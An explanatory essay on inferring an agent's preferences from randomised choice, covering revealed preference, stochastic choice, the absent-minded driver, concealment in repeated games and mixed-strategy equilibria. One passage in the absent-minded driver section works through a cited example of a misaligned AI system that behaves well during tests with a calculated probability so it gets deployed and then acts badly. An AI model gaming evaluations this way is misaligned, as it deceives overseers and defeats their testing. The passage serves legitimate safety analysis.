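# Inferring preferences from randomised and maximum-entropy behaviour

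## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour, and what does randomness change?

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a shopper, a firm, an animal or a computer program. An observer sees the agent's choices but not its preferences, so every conclusion depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The simplest assumption is that the agent always chooses the option it likes best.

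Economists built the theory of *revealed preference* on that assumption, starting with Paul Samuelson. In consumer theory, as Da Silva and Bonini (2026), in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, explain, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable thereby reveals a preference for the bundle in the basket. The same idea works outside shops. Call the set of options available in one choice a *menu*. If an agent picks A from a menu that also contains B, the observer reads A as at least as good as B. (Only "at least as good", because the agent may not care which of the two it gets.)

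A single choice can't conflict with this reading, but several choices together can. Suppose for now that the agent is never indifferent. If it takes A when B is available, and on another occasion takes B when A is available, no fixed ranking accounts for both choices. The *weak axiom* of revealed preference forbids such reversals, but it allows longer cycles. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A never reverses itself on any pair, yet no ranking accounts for its choices. The *strong axiom* forbids these cycles too. According to the encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference*, Houthakker showed that a consumer's demand satisfies the strong axiom exactly when some preference ordering accounts for it. If a continuity condition also holds, there is a *utility function*, which assigns each option a number so that the agent always takes the option with the highest number.

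An agent that consistently ranks A over B over C could have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 or of 100, 2 and 1, because its choices determine only the order of the utilities.

### What the numbers in a utility function mean

An observer needs to see choices between gambles to learn more than the order of an agent's preferences. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents who choose between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are never circular, that for any outcome ranked between two others the agent is indifferent between that outcome and some gamble on the other two, and that mixing the same third lottery into two lotteries never changes which of them the agent prefers. Any agent that meets these conditions has a utility function whose *expected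 value*, the average weighted by the probabilities, is higher for whichever lottery the agent prefers. The theorem guarantees only that this function exists, not that the agent calculates anything.

The proof also shows how to find the utilities. If A is the best outcome and C the worst, we can set their utilities at 1 and 0. We then offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and adjust p until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, the utility of B is 0.7.

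The utilities of 1 for A and 0 for C were arbitrary, and a statement such as "A has a utility of 25" means nothing until the scale is fixed. If A is 25 and C is 5, B becomes 19, and every comparison between lotteries stays the same, because multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to every expected value. Squaring the original utilities, however, can change the comparisons, because it lowers B to 0.49 but leaves A and C where they were. A gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A (and C otherwise) has an expected utility of 0.6 on both scales, which is lower than B's utility on the original scale and higher on the squared one. The choices therefore fix the ratio between gaps in utility. Here the gap between B and A is three-sevenths of the gap between C and B.

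All of this assumes that the agent would choose the same thing if it faced the same menu again, or would vary only between options it values equally.

### An agent that does not repeat itself

An agent that faces the menu {A, B, C} many times under identical conditions might choose A in 60 per cent of trials, B in 30 per cent and C in 10 per cent. People often choose this way. Tomasz Strzalecki's textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025) reports that people reverse a substantial share of their choices whether the trials are minutes or days apart, and Agranov and Ortoleva note that reversals occur even when subjects get no feedback to learn from.

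The claim that the agent prefers A now conflicts with 40 per cent of the data. If A has the highest utility and the agent always maximises, it should choose A over the other two options in every trial, so the first trial in which it takes B refutes that prediction.

One way to rescue the deterministic theory is to say that the agent is indifferent. If A, B and C all have the same utility, any choice is a best choice, so the theory allows a 60/30/10 split, but it also allows 10/30/60 or any other split. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, make the idea precise by asking whether some complete ranking exists such that, in every menu, the options the agent sometimes takes are exactly the top-ranked ones. They note that an agent who sometimes takes every option in every menu passes this test trivially. In one of their examples,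 an agent picks x over y in 99 per cent of trials. Indifference with a very lopsided tie-break would fit, but they find it more plausible that the agent prefers x and occasionally slips or has a change of mood.

Some behaviour does fail the test. In another of Ok and Tserenjigmid's examples, the agent splits evenly between x and y, splits evenly between x and z, and always takes y over z. If the even splits reflected indifference, x would be equal to both y and z, so y would be equal to z, which the last choice rules out. Ok and Tserenjigmid suggest that such an agent cannot compare x with the other two. Failing the test therefore rules out indifference as the explanation for the even splits, but passing it is compatible with almost any motive.

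Since indifference puts no constraint on the proportions, a utility description that is to account for the 60, the 30 and the 10 has to be a claim about frequencies: given these utilities, how often will the agent take each action? A few terms make such claims easier to state. The *action distribution* is the list of probabilities with which the agent takes each available action, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its *support* is the set of actions with a probability above zero, here all three. Its *entropy* measures how spread out it is:

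$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

For 60/30/10, the entropy is about 0.90. An agent that always took the same action would have an entropy of 0, and one that split evenly over three actions would have the maximum, about 1.10. Entropy measures how random the agent is but not which actions it favours, so an agent with the shares reversed, 10/30/60, has the same entropy.

A *mixed strategy* is a plan to pick among actions with stated probabilities. It is one possible cause of an action distribution, which only describes the behaviour. An agent can produce a 60/30/10 distribution without planning to. It might even follow a strict rule, such as taking A whenever some condition holds that the observer hasn't noticed. The agent's choice may then be determinate, with the probability measuring the observer's ignorance, a view Ok and Tserenjigmid trace to Charles Manski. "Identical trials" means trials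 that are identical as far as the observer can tell.

### Four readings of the same frequencies

Where might 60/30/10 come from? The literature offers several answers, and four of them matter most for what follows.

The agent may have one fixed ranking but sometimes fail to act on it, through a slip or a misjudgement. If serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, the options it chooses more often rank higher, so it prefers A to B and B to C.

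An agent that chooses A on 60 per cent of trials may have changing tastes and take whatever it likes best each time. The 60 per cent then measures how often it likes A best, and we need to infer a distribution over utility functions because no single ranking holds on every trial.

The agent may prefer to mix its choices. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) models this case, treating the choice frequencies as the best lottery the agent can build from the menu. In that case, the observer learns how the agent ranks lotteries, and the 10 per cent for C counts as part of what the agent wanted.

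An agent may also randomise strategically, because an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. For example, a goalkeeper would exploit a penalty taker who always shot left. If such an agent chooses A most often, that isn't evidence that A is the best option, because the agent has set its frequencies to stop the opponent from predicting its choice.

Each reading supports a different inference from the same three numbers. An observer will discount C if they take it for an error, but not if they take it for part of a deliberate mix. Ok and Tserenjigmid also consider a fifth reading, experimentation, in which the agent knows its favourite but occasionally tries the others.

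### Why the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one

If we treat the randomness as error, we can read the agent's preference order directly from how often it takes each action only if the errors still leave it taking each action more often than the ones it likes less.

Suppose an agent chooses between only A and B, and B is worth 1 more to it than A. On each trial, a random error distorts the comparison. Six times in ten it adds 2 in favour of A, and four times in ten it adds 3 in favour of B. These errors average out to zero, yet A looks better in 60 per cent of trials, so the agent chooses it in those trials. If the errors were symmetric around zero, the option chosen more often would be the better one. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) argue that nobody can infer preferences from random choices without assuming something about the distribution of the noise.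 They address this problem by also using the agent's response times.

Frequencies can also mislead because two processes produce them. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, model an agent that deliberates with probability α and then takes the best option in the menu. The rest of the time it chooses by intuition, with probabilities proportional to a weight w for each option, and that weight may reflect how salient or familiar the option is. The probability of taking x from menu S is

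$$\rho(x,S) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y\in S} w(y)} + \alpha\,[x \text{ is best in } S]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. Two quite different agents of this kind, both deliberating in 20 per cent of trials, produce the running example:

| True ranking | Weights of A, B, C | Choices from {A, B, C} | Choices from {B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 | 60/30/10 | B 80, C 20 |
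| B over A over C | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 60/30/10 | B 60, C 40 |

The agent in the lower row prefers B, but takes A twice as often because A comes to mind so easily. An observer who has seen choices only from the full menu cannot distinguish the two agents, but their choices differ when the menu contains only B and C. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from all menus of two and three options determine α, the ranking and (if the weights sum to 1) the weights. This result assumes that the agent works the way their model describes.

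### Identification and estimation

The two agents in the table illustrate the problem of *identification*, which is whether perfect knowledge of the action distribution would determine the utility function and, if so, up to which transformations. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), a paper on choice when attention takes effort, formally defines a parameter as identified if the analyst knows a mapping that recovers it from the population choice probabilities. These are the exact frequencies that unlimited data would reveal.

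When identification fails, we can only narrow the utility function down to a *feasible set*, the set of all utility functions consistent with the observed behaviour. This set depends on how we interpret the behaviour as well as on the data. If we treat a 60/30/10 split as indifference, the feasible set contains every function that assigns A, B and C equal utility. If we assume only that better actions are more frequent, it contains every function that ranks A above B and B above C, however large or small the gaps between them. A stronger assumption that ties exact probabilities to utilities, such as the logit rule, shrinks the set much further.

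When tastes change, the feasible set contains distributions over rankings, and it can stay large even when the observer has seen choices from every menu. Suppose there is a fourth option, D. One agent ranks the options A, B, C, D on half of its trials and B, A, D, C on the other half. Another ranks them A, B, D, C on half and B, A, C, D on the other half. If a menu contains A and B, each agent chooses A half the time and B half the time. If only one of A and B is available, both agents always choose it. They split evenly between C and D when those are the only options. An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two agents from their choices on any menu of these options, even though they never share a ranking.

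*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits the general result to Peter Fishburn and examines which restrictions solve the problem when the options are lotteries. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice frequencies determine the distribution of tastes if every taste the agent might have obeys expected utility. The 2026 paper finds that this also holds for one family of agents outside expected utility, those with an extra aversion to disappointment, but fails in a broader class that contains them. So identification depends on which tastes the observer is willing to rule out beforehand.

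*Estimation* is the separate question of how close a finite sample comes to the true frequencies. After 100 trials, an observed share of 60 per cent for A is compatible with a true probability of about 50 to 70 per cent. After 10,000 trials, the range is about 59 to 61. The support is harder to estimate than the large probabilities, since an action with a 1 per cent probability has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the first hundred trials. More trials solve both problems but don't help with identification. A million further choices from {A, B, C} would leave the two agents in the table just as hard to tell apart. A hundred choices from {B, C} would normally be enough to distinguish them, because the gap between 80 and 60 per cent is about four times the sampling error for a hundred choices.

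## When does a utility maximiser do best by randomising?

An agent that makes a single choice and maximises expected utility can't do better by randomising than by taking its best action, as a proof of a few lines shows. Higher expected utility therefore can't be the reason such an agent splits its choices 60/30/10.

Suppose the agent takes each action a with probability p(a), and the action's utility is u(a). The agent's expected utility is then

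$$U(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)$$

This is linear in the probabilities. Moving 0.1 of probability from C to A changes U by 0.1 × (u(A) − u(C)), whatever the other probabilities are. Now call the highest available utility u\*. The agent's shortfall from it is

$$u^* - U(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,\bigl(u^*-u(a)\bigr)$$

No term on the right is negative, so randomising never does better than the best action. The sum is zero only if every action with positive probability has utility u\*. An agent that loses no utility by randomising is therefore indifferent between all the actions it uses.

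The proof doesn't cover an agent whose objective includes an entropy term, or one that likes some lotteries for their own sake, because neither simply maximises expected utility. It also assumes that an action's utility doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to take it. That assumption can fail for an ordinary utility maximiser that forgets things or faces an opponent.

### Plans with many steps

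The argument carries over to most decisions that unfold over time. A pure plan specifies one action for every situation the agent might meet. If the agent picks a pure plan at random before it starts, its expected utility is an average of the plans' expected utilities, so it can't exceed that of the best plan.

The agent might instead randomise afresh at each decision. As *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) explains, Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two ways of randomising are equivalent for agents with *perfect recall*, which never forget what they have seen or done. So such an agent gains nothing from either.

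A lone agent gains nothing by randomising, even when it observes only part of its surroundings. *Randomness for Free* (2010) shows that the value of any random strategy for such an agent is an average of the values of pure strategies, so at least one of those pure strategies must do as well as the random one.

An agent can forget some things, such as whether it turned left or right an hour ago, and still gain nothing by randomising. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) proves a result, credited to John Isbell, that randomising can be strictly better only if the agent is *absentminded*, meaning that it can pass through the same situation twice without knowing whether it has been there before. If the agent isn't absentminded, each situation comes up at most once in any run. Its expected payoff is then linear in the probabilities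 it uses in any one situation, as long as its behaviour everywhere else is fixed. It can therefore switch to the best action there without loss, then do the same in every other situation, and end up with a pure plan at least as good as the random one.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's example of absentmindedness is a driver planning his trip home from a bar. His road has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

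Without a coin the driver can never get home, because any fixed rule makes him do the same thing at both intersections. Always exiting yields 0 and always driving on yields 1. Now let him drive on with probability p, drawn afresh at each intersection. He gets home if he drives on once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

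$$U(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. The payoff is no longer linear because he uses the same probability at both intersections. A single coin toss at the bar would not help, since it would commit him to the same action at both, and his expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1.

The driver ends up at the motel on 4/9 of nights, in the disastrous area on 3/9 and at home on 2/9. An observer who ranked the outcomes by frequency would rank home last, although it is the outcome the driver likes best.

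Someone who knows how the road works can do much better. Let the payoffs be 0 for the first exit, a for home and b for the motel, with a positive. The expected payoff is ap(1 − p) + bp², and if b is less than half of a, the best probability is

$$p=\frac{a}{2(a-b)}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{b}{a}=1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

If a driver drives on two-thirds of the time, his utility for the motel must be a quarter of the way from his utility for the disastrous area to his utility for home. This determines his utilities over the three outcomes, up to an arbitrary zero point and scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would give the same number, but the observer would have to offer the driver gambles. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), the motel is no better than the first exit, so b is zero and the driver exits half the time.

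The estimate is fairly sensitive to sampling error. If an observer sees the driver go straight on at the first intersection on 67 nights out of 100, the plausible range for b/a runs from about 0.13 to 0.34. If b is at least half of a, the driver never exits, so the observer learns only that b/a is 0.5 or more, however many nights they watch.

The formula also assumes that the driver sticks to the plan he made at the bar. Under that plan he reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so when he is at an intersection he should think there is a 3/5 chance that it is the first. If he then chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, the best choice is 1/3, not 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein show that he would keep his plan after reconsidering in this way only if its probability of driving on were 4/9, or a/(3(a − b)) in the general case.

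An observer who confuses the two kinds of driver will get the preferences wrong. From a frequency of 4/9, the planner's formula gives b/a = −1/8, which would mean the driver prefers the disastrous area to the motel. In fact, his payoffs are still 0, 4 and 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein think the driver ought to commit to the plan, but they take no firm view on how to resolve the conflict between the plan and the later reasoning. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the reasoning differs between the two stages but that no inconsistency follows. One way to reconcile the stages is for the driver to treat his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed and ask only what to do at this one, an approach Piccione and Rubinstein also work out. With p = 2/3, exiting and driving on are then both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Although he is indifferent,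 we can still learn about his preferences from how often he drives on, because at any other p (with beliefs to match) one of the two actions would be better.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generalises the example. Any decision problem with imperfect recall amounts to maximising a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, and absentmindedness raises the powers in that polynomial. In one of the paper's examples, a road has three intersections. Taking the third exit is worth 10, passing all three is worth 1, and taking either earlier exit is worth 0. If x is the probability of driving on at each intersection, the expected payoff is 10x² − 9x³, which is highest at x = 20/27, or about 0.74.

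A driver on this road might never find that optimum. If he always exits, driving on once only brings him to another intersection, where he exits for a payoff of 0. No single change helps him, so he could stay with a very bad plan, and an observer would learn nothing about the 10 from his behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues note that finding the best plan is computationally intractable in general. Methods that improve a plan step by step did reach the optimum in the selected benchmark problems where the researchers knew it, but the researchers also constructed a problem on which such methods do arbitrarily badly.

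The same problem can arise without a lapse of memory. In Isbell's version, as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, the decision maker is an organisation that gives the same simple instructions to agents who act at different points. Tewolde and colleagues apply the idea to testing an AI system in simulation, which works only if the system can't tell the test from real use. In their example, a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with the tester's) gets a payoff of 10 for acting badly once deployed and 1 for acting well. If it acts badly in a test, it gets 0 and is never deployed.

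With exactly one test before deployment, this is the driver's problem with a = 10 and b = 1, so the system does best by behaving well with probability 5/9. With n tests the probability is 10n/(9(n + 1)), which is 74 per cent for two tests and 93 per cent for five. With nine or more tests the system always behaves well, so an observer can't use the frequencies to distinguish it from a system that prefers to behave well.

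### Policies without memory

The driver meets at most two intersections, but an agent can face the same ambiguity at every step of a long task. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action distribution in every state of a sequential problem. If the agent sees the full state and the problem is finite, some deterministic policy is always optimal. In a partly observed problem, a *memoryless* policy can respond only to what the agent observes now.

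Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* shows with a small example that the best memoryless policy may have to be random. The example has two states, which look the same to the agent, and two actions, A and B. The state in effect records which action the agent took last. The agent earns a reward of R for switching to the other action and a reward of −R for repeating the last one.

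Suppose R is 1 and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it. An agent that always takes A (or always B) gains 1 at most once and loses 1 at all the remaining steps, for a total of −8 at best. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has an expected total of 0. An agent with memory could alternate between A and B and collect at least 8. Randomising therefore makes up for some, but not all, of the missing memory.

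An observer can infer much less about utilities from the frequencies here than in the driver's case. If every switch yields the same utility and every repeat yields the same lower utility, an even split is the best memoryless policy whatever the two values are. From a 50/50 split, the observer can then infer only that switching yields more utility than repeating. The split moves away from 50/50 in the long run only if repeating one action is worse than repeating the other.

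This agent needs a coin because it has no memory, which makes it absentminded in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense. *Randomness for Free* says that partial observation never calls for a coin, but that result is for agents that can use everything they have observed so far. An engineer may still have good reasons to build a memoryless agent. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that deciding whether a strategy with unlimited memory can meet a given specification is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Finding the best random memoryless strategy is also hard, but an algorithm for it exists.

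### Hiding private information

An agent that remembers everything can also have a reason to randomise if someone else is learning from its actions. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler analysed this problem in the 1960s using a repeated *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. One of two payoff tables is chosen at random, with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. The players then use that table in every round. Both see all the moves, but player 2 doesn't see the payoffs during play.

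Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, works through the case where player 1's payoffs are

$$G_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad G_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column. If A is the real table, player 1 can score only by playing Top, and if B is real, only by playing Bottom. In a single round, player 1 should play the row that can score, and will earn 1/2 on average, since player 2 can only guess.

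Over many rounds this is a poor strategy, because player 1's first move reveals which table is real, and player 2 can then choose the column that gives player 1 nothing for the rest of the game. Player 1 does better by ignoring the information altogether. The average of the two tables has 1/2 in the top-left and bottom-right corners and 0 elsewhere. Playing Top and Bottom with equal probability guarantees 1/4 per round on this average table, and in the long run no strategy guarantees more.

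Player 1 therefore plays the same 50/50 mix whether A or B is real. When A is real, half of the moves are Bottom, which can't yield any payoff. An observer who applied the linearity argument to each round would conclude that player 1 is indifferent between the rows. An observer who knows the game would learn nothing about which table is real, however many moves they saw.

If chance picks A with probability p, the average table has p in one corner and 1 − p in the other, and player 1's best concealing strategy is to play Top with probability 1 − p. If p is 0.8, player 1 plays Top only 20 per cent of the time, even when A is the real table and Top is the only row that can score. This frequency depends on how likely player 2 thinks A is, so an observer could infer that belief from it, but not which table is real.

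### When concealment is best

Hiding everything isn't always the best strategy, though in the game above it does better than revealing a little. Let u(p) be what player 1 can guarantee per round by ignoring the information, when player 2 believes that A is real with probability p. In this game, u(p) = p(1 − p). Player 1 could reveal a little by, for instance, playing Top in the first round with probability 0.7 if A is real and 0.3 if B is. Player 2's belief in A would then move from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal probability. If player 1 then concealed everything else, they would earn the average of u(0.7) and u(0.3), which is 0.21, compared with 0.25 from revealing nothing.

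In general, player 1 can split player 2's belief into any set of new beliefs whose weighted average is the original p. The best average that player 1 can reach in this way is the *concavification* of u, written cav u. It is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, and a concave function is one whose graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Aumann and Maschler's theorem states that the value per round of a long game approaches

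$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)=\max\Bigl\{\sum_s\lambda_s\,u(p_s)\;:\;\sum_s\lambda_s\,p_s=p\Bigr\}$$

where λ_s is the probability of moving player 2's belief to p_s, and these probabilities sum to 1. Complete concealment is optimal in the long run exactly when u(p) = cav u(p). Since p(1 − p) is concave, that holds for every p in the game above.

Renault contrasts it with two other games. In one, player 1 never wins anything but loses 1 at Bottom and Right if A is real, or at Top and Left if B is real. Playing Top in A and Bottom in B avoids every loss, even after player 2 has worked out which table is real. The other game has three columns:

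$$G_A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad G_B=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Here player 1 should choose a row at random once and then play it forever, choosing Top with probability 3/4 if A is real and 1/4 if B is. When the tables are equally likely, the guaranteed payoffs per round in long games are as follows.

| Game | Reveal nothing | Reveal everything | Best strategy | What an observer can learn |
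|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in one corner | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | Nothing about which table is real |
| Lose in one corner | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | Which table is real |
| Three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 | Which table is real, at odds of 3 to 1 |

In the three-column game, an observer who sees Top in the first round should put the probability of A at 3/4 and keep it there even after a thousand more rounds of Top. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, show more generally that whenever the payoff depends only on how the game goes in the long run, the informed player needs to reveal information only once, at the start.

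If the game has a known last round, player 1 has no reason to conceal the table in that round and should play the row that can score. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, calculate that in the concealment game with two or three rounds, the best strategy is to hide the information until the last round and then use it. The final move therefore reveals the table, even though the earlier ones don't. In longer games with a fixed end, the best strategy reveals a very small amount of information before the last round.

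They also tested how well people manage this. In the version that called for concealment, 33 pairs of subjects played 20 games each, lasting from one to five rounds, for payoffs ten times those above. The informed players averaged 3.14 in two-round games, where theory predicts 3.75, and 2.65 in five-round games, where it predicts 3.07. The uninformed players' choices matched the real table more often than they should have, so the informed players were revealing too much. But knowing the table never left them worse off on average than players in a control group who didn't know it. In the published version, Jacquemet and Koessler (2013) are more cautious about the agreement with theory, and report that the value of information doesn't always match the prediction but has the right qualitative properties. The subjects' mistakes are useful to an observer because their actions revealed information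 about their payoffs that optimal play would have hidden.

### An opponent who predicts

An agent with no secret may also need to randomise if an opponent can predict its actions. *Randomness for Free* notes that when two players act at the same time, random strategies can achieve more than any pure one, which its result rules out for a lone agent.

Suppose the penalty taker scores whenever the goalkeeper dives the wrong way and never otherwise. He shoots left with probability q, and the goalkeeper has learned q from watching earlier penalties. If the goalkeeper dives left, the taker scores with probability 1 − q, and if he dives right, with probability q. His chance of scoring is linear in q for either dive, as the proof requires. But the goalkeeper will choose the dive that makes it smaller, so the taker's chance of scoring is the lower of q and 1 − q, which is highest at q = 1/2.

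If the goalkeeper also dives left half the time, the taker scores half his penalties whichever side he chooses. The taker is indifferent between the two sides, so his chances of scoring no longer explain why he shoots left exactly half the time.

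## What does an equilibrium mix reveal about the player who uses it?

The penalty taker shoots left half the time because at any other frequency the goalkeeper would have a better side to dive to. The taker's mix therefore depends on the goalkeeper's *payoffs*, the utilities a player gets from each combination of actions. To learn a player's payoffs, an observer often has to look at the opponent's behaviour rather than the player's own.

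### The indifference condition

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, shows that a pair of mixes is an equilibrium exactly when, for each player, all the actions in the support have the same expected payoff and no action outside it has a higher one. This is because, once the opponent's mix is fixed, each player is in the same position as a lone agent, who can randomise without loss only among the best actions.

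In one of Osborne's examples, Column plays Centre with probability 1/3 and Right with probability 2/3. Row's payoffs are as follows.

| Row's action | Against Centre | Against Right | Expected payoff | Row's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 | 5/3 | 3/4 |
| Middle | 0 | 2 | 4/3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 5 | 0 | 5/3 | 1/4 |

Row plays Top three times as often as Bottom, although the two are equally good. Middle is worse, and Row never plays it. But Column never plays Left, even though it would give Column 5/2, the same as Centre and Right. So if a player never uses an action, an observer can conclude only that it is no better than the ones the player does use.

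Column's payoffs, not Row's, determine the 3/4 probability that Row plays Top. If Row played Top more often, Column would do best to play only Centre, and if Row played it less often, only Right. Osborne adds that the players needn't intend to keep each other indifferent. The equilibrium condition describes which patterns of play could persist, not how players arrive at them.

### A payoff that shows in the other player's behaviour

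Take a game in which Row gets x if the players choose Top and Left, 1 if they choose Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise, where x is positive. Column gets 1 whenever Row gets 0, and 0 otherwise. With Row's payoff first in each cell, the game is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | x, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right. These are equal only at p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects xq from Top and 1 − q from Bottom, and these are equal when

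$$q=\frac{1}{1+x}$$

There is no other equilibrium. If Row played Top more than half the time, Column would play only Right, and Row would then switch to Bottom. Row would also have a reason to switch if it played Top less than half the time.

| x | Row plays Top | Column plays Left | Row's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 50% | 10% | 0.90 |

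When x rises from 1 to 9, Top looks more attractive, but Column then plays Left so rarely that Row has no reason to play Top more often. An observer who knew the rest of the game could work out x as (1 − q)/q, where q is the share of rounds in which Column plays Left. If they watched only Row, they would see Top played half the time whatever x was. In a small sample, Column's frequencies give only a rough estimate of x. If Column plays Left in 25 of 100 rounds, the plausible range for x is about 2 to 5.

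Row's mix can also move in the opposite direction to Row's payoff. Suppose the game is zero-sum instead. Column now loses more from Top and Left as x grows, and Row's equilibrium probability of playing Top also becomes 1/(1 + x). At x = 3, Row plays Top in only a quarter of rounds. An observer who assumed that the more frequent action was the more valuable one would wrongly conclude that Row values Bottom more, and the evidence for that conclusion would look stronger as x grew.

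Sometimes the mistaken reading happens to give the right answer. In another game that Osborne analyses, two people want to attend the same concert, either B or S. Row gets 2 if both go to B and 1 if both go to S, Column gets 1 and 2, and each gets nothing otherwise. In the mixed equilibrium, Row goes to B two-thirds of the time. Row does prefer B, but Column's payoffs determine that frequency. If Column's payoff from S rose from 2 to 9, Row would go to B 90 per cent of the time. If instead Row's tastes changed to favour S, Row would still go to B two-thirds of the time.

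### Which payoffs fit an observed equilibrium?

Suppose an observer knows both mixes in a game with two actions each and knows that they form an equilibrium. Write g for how much more Row gets from Top than from Bottom when Column plays Left, and h for how much more Row gets from Bottom than from Top when Column plays Right. Row is indifferent when qg = (1 − q)h, so as long as h isn't zero

$$\frac{g}{h}=\frac{1-q}{q}$$

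In the game above, g is x and h is 1. The observer could work out x only because they already knew h. Otherwise, Column's mix would have revealed only the ratio of the gaps.

Row's feasible set, which contains every payoff table consistent with the equilibrium, is therefore large. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that a table of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium. A player with those payoffs is completely indifferent to the game, so they can't gain by acting differently.

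When Row uses every action, reversing the sign of all Row's payoffs also preserves the equilibrium, because it turns one equation into another with the same solutions. If Row got −x and −1 where the game above has x and 1, Row would want to avoid exactly the outcomes that Row now seeks. Row and Column would then share interests, but the same two mixes would still be an equilibrium, so an observer can't tell from the frequencies alone whether the players are opponents or allies.

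The observer also could not tell if 100 were added to both of Row's payoffs in the Left column, because this changes neither g nor h. Row would be far better off whenever Column played Left, but both players' equilibrium behaviour would stay the same. From choices between lotteries, an observer can determine utilities up to one scale factor and one added constant. Here there is a separate unknown constant for each of the opponent's actions.

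If the observer knows that the game is zero-sum, Row's mix becomes informative about Row's own payoffs, because Column's payoffs are Row's with the sign reversed. If both players also use both actions, the two mixes determine the whole payoff table up to an additive constant and a scale factor, which may be negative.

Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, in *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior*, exclude trivial explanations by requiring that every unused action be strictly worse than the ones in use. A linear program can then check whether any payoff table fits the data by maximising the margin between used and unused actions. But the x-game has no unused actions, so the table of zeros still passes this test.

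Their method also accepts several observations of the same game, which can determine the sign. Both people always going to B is another equilibrium of the concert game. If the observer sees the players do that on some occasions and mix on others, the strict condition implies that Row prefers B when Column goes there, which rules out the zeros and the reversed payoffs. Barman and colleagues also allow observations in which players have only some of their actions available, the equivalent of changing the menu. If Column could play only Left, Row would always play Top, and the observer would learn that x is positive.

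They stress that they are testing whether an equilibrium explanation exists and do not claim to recover the true payoffs. Indeed, if any payoff tables fit a single observed pair of mixes, so do very simple ones in which every row is a multiple of one row.

### Can choices in a game define its payoffs?

Some economists, most famously Ken Binmore, see payoffs as nothing more than a record of choices. On his account, saying that B has a higher payoff than A just means that the player chooses B when A is available. Lehtinen argues in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011) that the strategies people choose in a game can't define its payoffs.

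The dispute centres on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose Dove or Hawk. Each gets 3 if both choose Dove and 2 if both choose Hawk. If only one chooses Hawk, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Hawk is therefore better whatever the other player does, and Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that rational players will choose it. They disagree about whether Hawk's payoff is higher because players choose it.

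Lehtinen gives two reasons why it can't be. First, a player chooses a strategy, not an outcome, and so never compares all the outcomes. Nobody in the game can choose "both play Dove" over "both play Hawk". Second, if the theory is right, an observer sees only equilibrium play and never learns what the players would have chosen away from equilibrium.

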